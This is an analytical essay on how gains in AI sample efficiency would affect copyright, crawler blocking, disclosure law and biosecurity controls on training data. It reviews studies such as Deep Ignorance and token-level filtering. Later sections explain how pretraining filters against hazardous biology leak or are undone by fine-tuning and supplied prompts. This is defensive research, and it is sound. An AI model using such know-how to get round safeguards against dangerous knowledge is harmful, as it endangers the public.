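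The essay's most original point is that AI may struggle to learn new methods that little has been written about, a problem it calls the "paradigm tax". Current models know a great deal about the transformer, the network design behind nearly all large language models, because people have written millions of articles, tutorials and programs about it. If an AI system invents a replacement, no such material will exist for it. A person might understand the new design from one good paper, but a model with weak sample efficiency might not. AI could therefore match people at research on existing methods but fall behind them on the methods it invents. Developers could respond by having AI write many examples or by improving in-context learning, but this would take time and computation.

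Forethought expects another slowdown once training data is better than anything human experts can produce, because AI would then have to create improvements that developers can now get from people. It would be surprised if these problems more than doubled the length of the explosion. It is less confident about the period before parity, when developers may have to collect data on many separate research tasks.

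The essay suggests several ways to reach human-level sample efficiency: better training from scratch, in-context learning, synthetic data and new methods. It argues that a method developed on computer tasks should also work elsewhere, based on the difference between learning algorithms and trained models. AlphaZero's learning algorithm can master both chess and Go, even though a model trained to play chess can't play Go. Researchers could develop a method on one set of digital tasks and test it on very different ones, checking a few real-world tasks along the way. That makes transfer plausible, although digital tasks usually give quicker and clearer feedback than a workplace.

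The weakest premise is that faster AI research would produce a human-level learner during this period. The human brain shows that such a learner is possible, but not how hard it would be to find. Forethought treats software progress as reducing the need for both compute and data, but the usual estimates of that progress measure only the savings in compute. Forethought says that nobody knows how much the sample efficiency of training has improved, and it is unsure whether training from scratch will ever be as sample-efficient as people. Even if current methods cut data needs by a factor of 20, a gap of about 7,500-fold would remain, and closing it would take roughly three more advances of that size.

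After the 2026 game results, in-context learning looks like a more promising way to close the gap. If it did, owners of bulk text would keep whatever influence they have over pretraining, but a small specialised dataset would become more useful to anyone who obtained it.

Even if AI could learn as efficiently as humans, AI companies would need data from real workplaces. Forethought calculates that if 1,000 people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience in each job to learn from. Forethought is more uncertain about whether employers would refuse than about how long the recording would take. Many firms' private data sets them apart from competitors, and they now want assurances that AI companies will never train on it. Forethought expects most firms to give in eventually, perhaps under agreements that keep the resulting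 model for their own use. It guesses that AI will learn to automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the explosion. In this forecast, a firm could still withhold data from AI developers, but doing so would become harder once a competitor had adopted AI.

### Start-ups working on data efficiency

Investors are backing attempts to solve the problem sooner. Flapping Airplanes, a San Francisco company founded in late 2025, wants to train models with much less data and compute. The company estimates that people are 100,000 to 1 million times more data-efficient than current models, according to The Decoder. Its ideas include new loss functions and possibly a replacement for gradient descent, the standard way of adjusting a model's parameters. In October 2026 the company, which had no product, raised $1 billion at a valuation of $6 billion, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *AI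 lab Flapping Airplanes is now worth $6B*. The work Stanciuc describes is software to use Nvidia's chips more efficiently, which would save compute rather than data.

Jerry Tworek, a former OpenAI researcher, founded Core Automation in 2026 to develop models that keep learning after their initial training. The Decoder's *Ex-OpenAI researcher Jerry Tworek launches Core Automation* says the company is looking for learning algorithms that go beyond pretraining and reinforcement learning, and plans to automate its own research first. Axios (2026) reported in August that the company was seeking up to $500 million.

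This money shows that investors think better sample efficiency would be valuable, but it is weak evidence that a solution is near. Sequoia Capital's *Partnering With Flapping Airplanes*, which explains the firm's decision to invest, argues for making many research bets that are each unlikely to succeed, including some that could take five to ten years.

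## Copyright, crawling limits and disclosure rules

Authors and publishers can use copyright to limit what developers train on, website owners can block web crawlers, and governments can make developers disclose their data. About 2 trillion tokens of openly licensed text are already available, so a gain in data efficiency far short of human level would let a developer do without most of the text that owners now withhold. Owners of text with no substitute would keep more of their bargaining power. A much smaller training set would also be easier to inspect.

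### What copyright holders can stop

In the US, authors and publishers can sue a developer that copies their work without a licence. Developers usually reply that training is fair use, an exception that allows some unlicensed copying. Courts decide by weighing the purpose of the copying, the nature of the work, how much of it the developer copied and the effect on the market for the original.

The best-known payment to authors came from a piracy case, in which three authors sued Anthropic for downloading books from pirate libraries to train Claude. JURIST's *Judge approves record $1.5 billion AI copyright settlement involving Anthropic* (2026) reports that Judge William Alsup had ruled earlier in the case that AI companies could train on books they had bought legally but not on pirated ones. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion, which AI Law Wiki puts at roughly $3,000 for each of about 500,000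 works. The court gave final approval on 20 July 2026, and Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026) reports that several appeals followed. Silicon Canals points out that the settlement leaves Alsup's ruling on fair use intact. That ruling does not bind other courts, but under it a developer who buys one copy of a book can train on it without asking the author.

A larger case, which combines about a dozen lawsuits against OpenAI before Judge Sidney Stein in Manhattan, was still undecided in November 2026. Some of the suits also name Microsoft, and the plaintiffs include the *New York Times* and the Authors Guild. *Friends of the Court Flock to the OpenAI Copyright Fight* (Hendrix, 2026) reports that the parties asked Stein in September to decide fair use without a trial. The publishers assert rights in 10.8 million works, according to *OpenAI quotes 20 briefs, US government included,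 against New York Times* (Rijo, 2026). The US government has sided with the developers. If the developers win before Stein and on appeal, copyright will do little to restrict training in the US, however much text a model needs.

In the first US appeals ruling on AI training, on 29 September 2026, the Third Circuit rejected a fair use defence by Ross Intelligence, which had trained a legal search engine on material from its rival Westlaw (Claims Journal, *Appeals Court Upholds Thomson Reuters' Landmark Win in AI Training Lawsuit*, 2026). The search engine only returned passages from court opinions, so it was not a generative model. Little text was at stake, as Brinsa explains in *Fair Use Looks Past the Model* (2026). Ross's contractors wrote about 25,000 training memos, using questions based on Westlaw's headnotes, the short summaries its editors write for each point of law. The ruling covered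 2,243 headnotes, fewer than one in 12,000 of Westlaw's 28 million. Editors try to keep each headnote to 800 characters, so these came to roughly 450,000 tokens, less than 1/400 of the language an adult has taken in.

Ross argued that it had taken only a tiny share of Westlaw's material. The court was not persuaded, because each headnote is a complete work and Ross could have written its questions from ten million free court opinions. A developer that trained a model to do a profession's work from a very small dataset could therefore still infringe copyright.

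The court also distinguished ease from necessity, writing that "ease is not a justification for copying". If developers could train good models on openly licensed text, they would find it harder to argue that they needed to copy anything else. Greater data efficiency might therefore strengthen a rights holder's case while reducing the number of developers who want the text. The legal benefit may be small for generative models, though. The court thought Ross had barely changed the purpose of the headnotes and was building a direct substitute for Westlaw, whereas Alsup found that training Claude on books was fair use.

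### What openly licensed text can do

Anyone may use text whose copyright has expired or never existed, or whose owner has released it under an open licence. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected 7.6 terabytes of such text in English from 30 sources. After they removed duplicates, poor scans and most of the computer code, 1.8 terabytes remained. At the paper's rate of four bytes a token, that is about 460 billion tokens. Patents make up more than a third of this text and ordinary web pages only about 3 per cent.

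Kandpal and colleagues used this text to train two models called Comma, each with 7 billion parameters. The first was trained on 1 trillion tokens, including up to six passes over the better sources. The second was trained on 2 trillion, with up to 16 passes over some sources. The table compares them with models trained on unlicensed text, and the average covers 11 tests. MMLU tests academic knowledge, HellaSwag tests everyday situations, and HumanEval tests programming, with ten attempts allowed at each problem.

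| Model | Tokens read in training | Average | MMLU | HellaSwag | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 7B | 1 trillion | 53.4 | 34.8 | 76.2 | 19.9 |
| Comma, first model | 1 trillion | 54.7 | 42.4 | 62.6 | 36.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | 2 trillion | 55.8 | 45.8 | 76.2 | 26.1 |
| Comma, second model | 2 trillion | 57.4 | 49.8 | 64.4 | 44.2 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 71.3 | 77.0 | 77.0 | 94.5 |

The Comma models, trained on openly licensed text, performed about as well as Meta's 2023 models of the same size and amount of training. They did worse on everyday situations, probably because few people openly license their blogs or writing about hobbies and sport. Qwen3, which was trained on more text, did far better overall, but its design is also newer, so we can't tell how much of its lead comes from the extra text.

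In a smaller experiment that compared the quality of the text more directly, Kandpal and colleagues trained identical models on 28 billion tokens from each of several collections. The model trained on their own collection of open text averaged 40.8, against 43.7 for one trained on FineWeb, a carefully filtered collection of web pages. Open text was therefore somewhat less useful per token on these tests.

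The largest open collection, described in *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2025), is multilingual and contains about 2 trillion tokens of government documents, old books and newspapers, scientific papers, code and reference works. Langlais and colleagues trained two small models on it. The larger, with 1.2 billion parameters, nearly matched Google's Gemma 3 1B on grammar in many languages, scoring 79.7 per cent against 79.9. It scored only 52.6 per cent at choosing the right ending for a short story, compared with 59.4 for Gemma and 50 for random guessing. They say the collection is currently large enough only for small models, though they believe a great deal of open text remains uncollected.

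The amount of text that is legally safe to use depends on unsettled law. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026), which describes a Dutch collection, excludes "share-alike" licences because a model trained on such text might have to carry the same licence. Kandpal's group accepts these licences in the Common Pile. Excluding Stack Exchange and the Wikimedia sites, which use them, would remove 8 per cent of its filtered text, including some of the sources the group rated most highly. The group left out text written by language models because no court has settled whether a model trained on unlicensed text can produce output that is free to use. A less cautious developer could get much of the benefit of contested books by training on the output of a model trained on them.

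Using only permissively licensed text can reduce accuracy only slightly on a specialised task. *Calibrated Evidence Inference With a Small, Permissively Licensed Open Model* (2026) compares fine-tuning on 2,657 articles with fine-tuning on the 1,431 of them that have permissive licences. Accuracy was 1.2 percentage points lower with the smaller set, with a plausible range of 0.3 to 2.1. Both versions started from an already pretrained model, so the result doesn't show how well a model would perform if it were trained without any contested text.

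### How small a gain would be enough

A leading model trained on 30 trillion tokens uses 15 times as much text as Common Corpus contains and 65 times as much as the filtered Common Pile. On a simple count of tokens, a developer would need to become that much more data-efficient to train a comparable model on either collection alone. Matching an adult human's efficiency would require a gain of about 150,000 times.

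Training on the same text repeatedly would supply part of the smaller gain. By Muennighoff's formula, four passes over Common Corpus would be worth about 7.4 trillion tokens, so only a further fourfold gain would be needed. For the Common Pile, the remaining gain would be about 18-fold. If a token of open text were worth half as much as a token of good web text, both figures would double, but they would still be thousands of times smaller than the gap between models and people.

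The best training methods, which include repeating text, reduce the amount of text needed 10- to 20-fold. If that held for trillions of tokens, Common Corpus might be large enough to train a competitive model, but the training would take an enormous amount of computation. For now, a developer who wanted to compete with the leading models using only open text would probably run short of chips as well as text.

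The table shows what larger gains would mean for a developer that now needs 30 trillion tokens. It assumes books of 100,000 words, a price of $3,000 per book, as in the Anthropic settlement, and a person who reads 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year.

| Fall in data needs | Tokens needed | Compared with Common Corpus | Cost at $3,000 a book | Time for one person to read it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
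| None | 30 trillion | 15 times as much | $675 billion | 750,000 working years |
| 10 times | 3 trillion | 1.5 times as much | $67.5 billion | 75,000 working years |
| 1,000 times | 30 billion | 1.5 per cent | $675 million | 750 working years |
| 100,000 times | 300 million | 0.015 per cent | $6.75 million | 7.5 working years |

If the amount of data needed fell tenfold, open text would be almost enough, and a developer could make up the difference by repeating some of it. Rights holders could still charge for text that improves the result, but refusing to sell would no longer prevent a developer from training a competent model. After a thousandfold fall, Common Corpus would contain 67 times as much text as the developer needed, so the developer could discard the patents and badly scanned newspapers and keep only the best text. After a fall of 100,000 times, the developer would need about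 2,250 books. A start-up could pay every author $3,000, or it could follow Alsup's ruling and buy one copy of each book, for $45,000 at $20 a copy.

The $3,000 was compensation for piracy, and nobody has established it as the price of a licence. It still illustrates how a gain in efficiency could make it practical to pay authors yet leave them worse off. A developer that needs only 2,250 books can choose them from millions, and can turn to another author if one asks too much.

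Wealthy developers might still buy text after a gain in sample efficiency, because more data would still improve their models. But by Hoffmann's formula, each extra token of ordinary text would reduce the loss by about half as much as it does today after a tenfold gain, a seventh as much after a thousandfold gain and a twenty-fifth as much after a gain of 100,000. The price of text need not fall as far, because a company selling reliability might pay well for a small improvement. Tucker and colleagues point out that a system that succeeds 99 per cent of the time completes 99 tasks on average before it makes an error, while one that succeeds 99.9 per cent of the time completes 999.

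Authors also worry about competition from machine-written books. Rijo reports that several outside briefs in the OpenAI case argue against "market dilution", the idea that courts should weigh this competition as a harm against fair use. A more data-efficient model could flood the market just as easily. But if its developer had trained it only on open text, authors would have no copying to sue over.

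### Websites that block or charge crawlers

Developers collect web pages with crawlers, programs that follow links and download what they find. A website owner can ask crawlers to stay away in a file called robots.txt, but their operators can ignore it. The owner can also forbid copying in the site's terms of service. Logins, paywalls and technical blocks are harder to get around. In July 2025 Cloudflare, a company that handles traffic for a large share of the web, began blocking AI crawlers by default for new customers and testing a system that charges their operators for each page.

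In the EU, a website's request that crawlers stay away can have legal force. Copyright law there allows anyone to copy public pages for text and data mining unless the owner has opted out. *GPT-NL Public Corpus* explains that the opt-out for web content need only be machine-readable, and that robots.txt is only one way to opt out.

Kandpal and colleagues note that blocking rose sharply from mid-2023. Langlais and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that terms of service restricted crawling for 45 per cent of C4, a widely used collection of web text, and that website owners had fully blocked crawling of 5 per cent, with the best sources affected most. The two groups may overlap, so a developer that obeyed every restriction would lose at most half the text. A twofold gain in data efficiency would make up for that loss in quantity, but might not for the loss in quality.

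Blocking a crawler also doesn't affect copies that already exist. Common Crawl, a non-profit archive, holds over 300 billion web pages, which *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) estimates at more than 100 trillion tokens. A developer that needed 3 trillion could take them from the archive without crawling any websites. Copyright owners could still sue, but they could no longer stop the copying in advance.

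If training needed 100,000 times less data, website owners would find it difficult to block crawlers even from new pages. They often recognise a crawler by how many pages it requests. A developer would need 300 million tokens, which is about 1.2 gigabytes, or about 900,000 pages at Common Crawl's average of some 330 tokens a page. A crawler that spread its requests over 10,000 websites would take about 90 pages from each, no more than a keen reader might open.

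Crawler limits would remain useful for pages with current information. However efficiently a chatbot was trained, it has to fetch this morning's news to answer questions about it. A publisher can charge for each visit, and that income depends on how many questions people ask and only slightly on how much training data developers need.

### Disclosure laws

Governments can also require developers to say what they trained on. The EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content. Under the European Commission's July 2025 template, companies must list the main datasets and, for text they crawled themselves, the top 10 per cent of web domains by volume. Smaller companies can list fewer domains. This duty has applied to new models since August 2025, and models already on the market have until August 2027. Companies must also have a policy for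 respecting copyright opt-outs. The Act gave the Commission power to enforce these duties from August 2026.

California's AB 2013, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires anyone who offers a generative AI system to Californians to post a summary of its training data. The summary must cover the sources or owners of the data, its approximate size, whether the developer bought or licensed it, and whether it includes copyrighted works, personal information or machine-generated data. xAI sued in December 2025 to block the law, arguing that it would force developers to reveal trade secrets.

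Neither law lets anyone stop a training run. Disclosure gives authors evidence for a lawsuit or a negotiation, and it shows outsiders roughly what a model was trained on. It can do both at any level of data efficiency. If developers needed ten or a thousand times less data, a list of the main domains would cover more of what they used, and if they needed 100,000 times less, they could name every book.

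Developers would also have more reason to resist disclosure. A list of domains is little help to a rival today, because the rival would still have to collect, filter and process trillions of tokens. If 2,250 well-chosen books were enough to train a model, the list might be the company's most valuable secret, and xAI's objection would be stronger. Legislators could address that objection by having companies disclose the list confidentially to a regulator, though authors would then have to rely on the regulator to notice their books.

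Some data-efficient models might fall outside the European duty. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ operations of training compute as a sign that a model is general-purpose. The q0 experiment used about a hundredth of that. Its model was far too weak to matter, but a future method that needed less text and less compute could produce a capable model below the threshold.

Distillation is a problem for disclosure at any scale. A developer could truthfully describe a small training set written by another company's model and still reveal almost nothing about the human text behind it. Both sets of disclosure rules cover machine-generated data, but this helps only if the other company's disclosures about its own training data are informative.

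### Reading the whole training set

An adult has taken in about 200 million tokens of language. One person could read that much in 10,000 hours, and ten people could do it in six months. A current model's training set is too large for people to read. At the same pace, even a 1 per cent sample of 30 trillion tokens would take one person 7,500 working years.

Developers now rely on software to inspect their data, and it misses a good deal. When Langlais and colleagues removed personal information from Common Corpus, a standard tool found only 55 to 60 per cent of the texts that contained phone numbers, and adding their own rules raised that to 85 per cent. Phone numbers are relatively easy to find because they follow a few fixed patterns. A person would be much better than software at noticing that a passage describes a patient who never agreed to publication, or that it gives dangerous advice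 in harmless-looking language.

People are also better at checking licences. A common problem is "license laundering", in which someone reposts a copyrighted work with an open licence attached. Kandpal's group could not check every page, so it checked the 1,000 largest web domains by hand and picked out more than 2,000 YouTube channels. With 2,250 books, a few lawyers could examine every contract. An inspector could then certify that a developer had paid or had permission from each author.

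Small training sets would make inspection possible, but nothing would oblige developers to use them. A company would have good reason to train an efficient learner on everything it can get, because more data could still improve performance. Inspection would become easier only if regulators or customers insisted on a reviewed dataset, or if the developer gained so little from extra text that it preferred to avoid the legal risk.

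Inspectors' mistakes would also do more harm if models learned more efficiently. Current models usually need to see a fact many times before they can recall it reliably, so a single stray page often does little harm. A model that learned from as little data as a person might remember somebody's address, or a deliberately planted falsehood, from one mention. Inspectors would have to be far more thorough than today's filters, and they would need some assurance that the developer had trained on the text it showed them.

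### Text with no substitute

A more data-efficient model needs fewer examples, but it still cannot learn a fact from text that contains no trace of it. A newspaper's archive contains ordinary English, which a developer can get elsewhere, and reporting that appeared nowhere else. Greater efficiency would make the ordinary English less valuable and might make the reporting more valuable.

Tucker and colleagues show why economists could disagree about the overall effect. Besides the version of their model in which a gain in efficiency multiplies a developer's data, they consider one in which it works like adding a fixed amount of data c:

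f_new(d) = f(d + c)

This version suits a developer that brings in knowledge from other sources, for example by starting from a pretrained model. Suppose a company has 1 billion tokens and the gain is equivalent to another 9 billion. By Hoffmann's formula, one more token would reduce the loss by only about a twentieth as much as it would without the gain. If the gain instead made each token equivalent to ten, one more token would reduce the loss by about half as much. A seller of ordinary text would do badly in either case, but much worse if a free pretrained model could replace the text.

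The formula treats all tokens alike, so it is of little use for text on a subject that other sources do not cover. The value of such text often depends on whether there is enough of it to train a useful system at all. Tucker and colleagues give the examples of ancient languages, which survive in a limited number of fragments, and expensive medical tests. A hospital with 500 records of a rare disease may have too few to train a useful system today. If 500 became enough, the records would go from nearly worthless to valuable. Tucker and colleagues also expect developers to pay doctors and lawyers well to label data if each label becomes more useful.

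The hospital's bargaining power would depend on how many others had similar records. A developer that needs 50,000 cases may have to deal with every large hospital in the country, but if it needs only 500, it can choose among them. Greater sample efficiency therefore helps the only owner of a type of data more than it helps one of many owners.

Small datasets are also easier to take. According to Brinsa, Ross tried to get into Westlaw with the credentials of a law firm that had invested in Ross, and a Ross employee used a student account while hiding that he worked for a competitor. A single subscriber could copy 450,000 tokens in an afternoon. Owners of private data would have to watch individual users closely. For some owners, a contract limiting what customers may do would be more useful than copyright, which protects a text's wording but not the facts in it.

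### Privacy and safety

Copyright and crawler charges exist mainly to pay people who write. They protect privacy only by accident, since the person a text describes seldom owns its copyright. A smaller training set would make it easier to leave out personal information, but Tucker and colleagues expect each remaining record to reveal more. A shop would need fewer purchases to work out that a customer was pregnant, and companies would be more reluctant to delete old data when asked because it would be more useful to them. Privacy would then depend more on rules about what companies may infer and keep.

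These controls do even less for safety. A publisher will normally license a text to anyone who pays, whatever they plan to build. Much advanced science is also openly licensed. The filtered Common Pile, for example, includes 3.8 million biomedical articles from PubMed Central, or about 37 billion tokens. If data needs fell a thousandfold, that source alone would contain more text than a developer needed to train a leading model. Copyright would not keep hazardous biology out of such a model, so anyone who wanted to exclude it would have to identify and withhold the dangerous material.

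## Restricting access to dangerous data

A language model usually can't help anyone with a subject that is absent from its training data. Developers can therefore keep knowledge of hazardous biology out of a model by removing text about it before pretraining, and laboratories can restrict who gets hazardous data. If models learned from far fewer examples, filters would no longer reliably keep out widely published knowledge. Limits on data that only a few laboratories hold would last longer, though the theft of even a small amount of that data would then matter.

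Hausenloy, McClements and Thakur (2024) made an early general case for this approach in *Towards Data Governance of Frontier AI Models*. They asked how control over data could limit dangerous abilities, whereas most earlier work on data had dealt with harm to the people who supply it or appear in it, such as breaches of copyright or privacy. Besides filtering, they proposed better security for datasets, identity checks by companies that sell data, and "canary tokens", which are unusual strings that an owner hides in a dataset to detect unauthorised training. They acknowledged that data is hard to control, partly because models can increasingly generate it. They also warned that more data-efficient models could threaten the whole approach.

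### Filtering the training text

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) report the most thorough public test of filtering. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on 550 billion tokens, with and without text related to biological weapons. To build the filters, they had a language model read about 15,000 papers on hazardous biology and pick out 6,178 technical terms. Their strict filter removed every document containing at least two of these terms, or 8 to 9 per cent of all documents. A milder filter sent those documents to a classifier, a small model trained to tell hazardous biology from ordinary biology, and kept the ones classified as ordinary. Building and running the milder filter took less than 1 per cent of the computation used for training.

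O'Brien and colleagues measured the result with WMDP-Bio, a public set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is relevant to weapons but harmless in itself. Always picking the longest answer scores 46 per cent on the original test, so they removed questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. They also used a harder version in which the model rates each answer without seeing the others. Guessing scores about 25 per cent on both versions.

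| Filter | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | General knowledge |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 43.0 | 36.3 | 56.1 |
| Strict throughout | 35.4 | 24.4 | 55.5 |
| Strict, then milder in the final stage of pretraining | 34.0 | 26.8 | 57.9 |
| Milder throughout | 35.3 | 25.7 | 57.4 |

On the harder version, the filtered models did no better than guessing, and they lost almost no general knowledge. They still scored about ten points above chance on multiple choice, perhaps because the options contained clues. The unfiltered model didn't know much either, because the researchers stopped training once it reached 50 per cent on the original test. The experiment therefore can't show how well filtering would work on a leading model.

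Anyone can train an open-weight model further, so the researchers tried to teach the filtered models the missing subject using about 24,000 papers. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens of this training, more than ten times as much as models whose knowledge the researchers had tried to suppress after pretraining. Further training on ordinary Wikipedia text undid that suppression but did not affect the filtered models.

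O'Brien and colleagues admit that 300 million tokens is not much training in absolute terms. They think getting good text to train on may be harder for an attacker, and note that the WMDP datasets and tests cost over $200,000 to make. A model that needed fewer examples would lower that cost. Filtering also failed to stop models from answering correctly when the prompt included a passage containing the answer.

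The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that filtering training data works better for broad areas of knowledge than for narrower behaviours. A model can't recite a laboratory method that was missing from its training data, but a behaviour such as rudeness doesn't depend on any particular document.

### Larger models and filtering

Filtering has so far had a larger effect on larger models. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried to remove medical knowledge from models while keeping the rest of biology. They filtered individual tokens, so a document could lose one medical sentence and keep the rest. Their models ranged from 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, an unfiltered model needed one seven-thousandth of the compute to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. When they removed whole documents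 instead, it needed about one-thirtieth. The filtered models also scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions.

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) found the same trend in models of up to 5 billion parameters. They also developed a way to avoid training a separate model for each group of users. During pretraining, text on virology, cybersecurity or nuclear physics mainly updates a small module reserved for that subject. The developer can then switch the virology module off for the public and leave it on for vetted researchers. Switching modules off removed knowledge roughly as well as filtering did, and it required one training run instead of five.

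However, filtered models can keep improving even as the gap widens. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, studied models that read sequences of amino acids instead of words. They removed viral proteins from the training data of models with 8 million to 3 billion parameters. As the models grew, the filtered ones improved 36 per cent as much as the unfiltered ones at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. A regulator worried about misuse would care how capable the filtered models are, even if they fall further behind the unfiltered ones.

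The filter's effect was also easy to reverse. Further training on the missing viral sequences restored nearly all of the lost performance with a modest amount of compute, although larger models needed more. Most of these sequences are public, so the filter does little to stop anyone who can download them and train the model further.

Developers vary in how much they filter. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a language model, mentions removing personal data and sexual content, and leaves tailored detection of specific harms to future work.

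### Security levels for biological data

A laboratory can keep new data off the internet, so it has far more control over that data than a developer has over text that is already public. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 100 researchers have called for action to prevent the misuse of AI in biology.

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) contains the most detailed proposal. It sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels according to what an AI system could learn from it. Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. Level 1 covers the general make-up of viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Level 2 covers properties such as which species a virus can infect, and Level 3 covers how human viruses spread, cause disease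 and evade immunity. Level 4 covers variants more dangerous than those found in nature. The restrictions would apply only to newly created data. They would cover about 1 per cent of biological data, according to an estimate in *Bioinfohazards*, Cognitive Revolution's interview with one of the proposal's authors.

Controls would become stricter at each level, and include logs of who used the data, limits on how much a user can download and software that flags unusual behaviour. For the most hazardous data, Bloomfield and colleagues recommend trusted research environments, in which approved scientists send their programs to a secure computer that holds the data and releases only checked results. Scientists could train a model there, but could not take away its parameters if the data was hazardous enough. Health researchers in England and the United States already work this way with patient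 records, though not for large AI training runs.

Restrictions could also slow useful science. A blog post, *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), praises the proposal but asks how it would have worked in the first days of the pandemic. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant outbreak. That would help once officials had recognised the outbreak, but scientists may need the data to recognise it.

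Other proposals would combine security with wider sharing or control access to models rather than data. Judd (2026), in *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy*, argues for managed access partly because American biological data is scattered across incompatible systems. NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) would check the users of the more dangerous models. Controls on both data and models are necessary if a model can pass on what it learned from restricted data.

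### How much a filter can miss

Suppose a collection contains H tokens of hazardous text, a filter misses a share m of them, and a model needs n tokens to learn the hazardous skill. The filter works only if:

m · H < n

If a model needs n hazardous tokens to learn a skill and sample efficiency rises by a factor of a, it needs only n/a, so the filter can let through only 1/a as many. For example, a filter that misses 2 per cent of 10 billion hazardous tokens leaves 200 million. This is too few for a model that needs a billion tokens to learn the skill, but more than enough after a tenfold gain in sample efficiency, when the model needs only 100 million. After a thousandfold gain, the filter would have to miss fewer than one hazardous token in 10,000.

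O'Brien's list of terms caught about 98 per cent of the hazardous papers in a test. On a more varied set of documents, more than half of what it flagged was harmless. Catching the last 2 per cent would probably mean discarding much more ordinary biology.

Public knowledge is especially hard to remove because it appears in many places. If a filter misses each document with a probability of 2 per cent, independently of the others, its chance of removing every copy of a fact found in k documents is 0.98^k. That is 98 per cent for a fact in one document and 13 per cent for a fact in 100. A single surviving copy usually does little harm today, but a model that learned as readily as a person might need only one. Real filters tend to miss similar documents together, so the figures would differ, but a widely repeated fact would still be more likely to survive.

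Experiments with current models already show that small leaks can undermine data filtering. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, trained a small model on children's stories in English and Spanish and tried to remove the Spanish. The benefit of filtering fell quickly when even a few Spanish stories got through. Rathi and Radford deliberately added errors to their filter's labels and found that small increases in the error rate made filtering much less effective. They note that GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English web pages, although its developers had selected English documents.

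Shilov and colleagues propose a method that tolerates more mistakes than filtering does. They reserve part of the network for the unwanted subject, train that part on the text they have identified, and delete it afterwards. Unidentified text on the subject also tends to update the reserved part, so deleting it removes much of what the filter missed. On Wikipedia, this removed biology with less damage to other knowledge than filtering did, but training took about 6 per cent more compute. The method might offset a moderate gain in sample efficiency, although the models tested had at most 254 million parameters.

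Filtering has been found to work better on larger models, but this may not hold for a model with human-level sample efficiency. Larger models are only somewhat more sample-efficient than smaller ones, while a human-level learner would be thousands of times more so. Rathi and Radford themselves suggest that the trend could reverse, because a sufficiently capable model might learn a dangerous skill from a few examples the filter missed.

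### Working out what is missing

Even after perfect filtering, a model might use the remaining general knowledge to infer what was removed, just as an expert can sometimes guess the result of a paper they haven't read. Such inference is different from learning quickly from examples. A model that needs only one example of something still needs that example, unless it can derive the answer from related knowledge. A better learner would probably be better at both, but nobody knows how closely the two abilities are correlated.

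The protein experiments are somewhat reassuring. When Maiwald and colleagues removed only some families of viruses from the training data, performance fell mainly on those families, and the models didn't readily make up the loss by learning from the others. But some of the knowledge does carry over from permitted data. Further training on laboratory measurements of non-viral proteins, which the filter allowed, recovered part of the lost ability to predict mutations in viral proteins.

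Bloomfield and colleagues base their levels on the assumption that models can generalise only to a limited extent from a virus's genetic sequence to its effects. They argue that cells and bodies are so complex that the sequence alone is a poor guide to how easily a virus spreads or how ill it makes people, so a model would need measurements of those effects. They acknowledge that some existing models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that the levels would need revision if models could generalise well enough from plentiful sequence data. That would be a serious problem, because huge numbers of sequences are already public.

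Users can also supply the missing knowledge in a prompt. If a future model could learn a new subject from its prompt as well as an expert learns from a paper, keeping that paper out of pretraining would achieve little once a user had a copy. The developer of a closed model could still monitor prompts and refuse some requests. O'Brien's group found that suppressing knowledge after pretraining helped stop filtered models from using hazardous passages in a prompt, but no defence they tested withstood supplied text combined with further training.

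### Training only on approved text

Greater sample efficiency would also let developers avoid filters. A developer that needs 30 trillion tokens has to take most of the text it can find and then search it for hazardous material. One that needed only 300 million could train only on books that reviewers had approved, and the reviewers could replace any book they were unsure about.

Current models already show a small version of this advantage. When Rathi and Radford set their filter to remove far more text, including much that was harmless, sufficiently large models could still learn permitted subjects from the rest. The stricter filters reduced performance on all subjects, but a better learner would lose less. That could make it practical for a developer to remove all advanced biology from a general-purpose chatbot and train a separate model, or a removable module, for vetted biologists.

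An approved collection would also make refusals easier to teach. In Rathi and Radford's experiment, the model trained with medical tokens hidden learned to refuse medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without noticeably increasing its refusals of ordinary questions. It seems to have learned to tell familiar subjects from unfamiliar ones, which counts against the worry that a model must understand a dangerous subject to recognise questions about it.

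Greater sample efficiency would make it practical to train a model only on an approved collection, but it would also make that restriction easier to undo. If a new learner needed a hundred times less data, about 240 papers could replace the 24,000 that O'Brien's group used, and a small group could gather them in a week. An approved collection would therefore offer good protection for a model that its developer kept on its own computers, but very little for an open-weight model whenever the missing knowledge was public. It would also not stop a developer who wanted the dangerous ability, because that developer could train on the excluded material.

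### Data that only a few laboratories hold

Keeping public knowledge from a model that learned as efficiently as a person would be almost impossible. A student with a good library can learn a great deal of virology, and such a model could too. Filtering training data would still be worthwhile for closed models, because users would have to find and supply the relevant text themselves, which would give the developer a chance to notice.

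Unpublished measurements are much easier to withhold. Growing the organism and running the experiment take skilled staff and a suitable laboratory. A summary of a National Academies report, *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026), notes that good biological datasets are scarce outside a few areas such as protein sequences and structures. An authority that wanted to restrict the most hazardous measurements would have to deal with only a few institutions.

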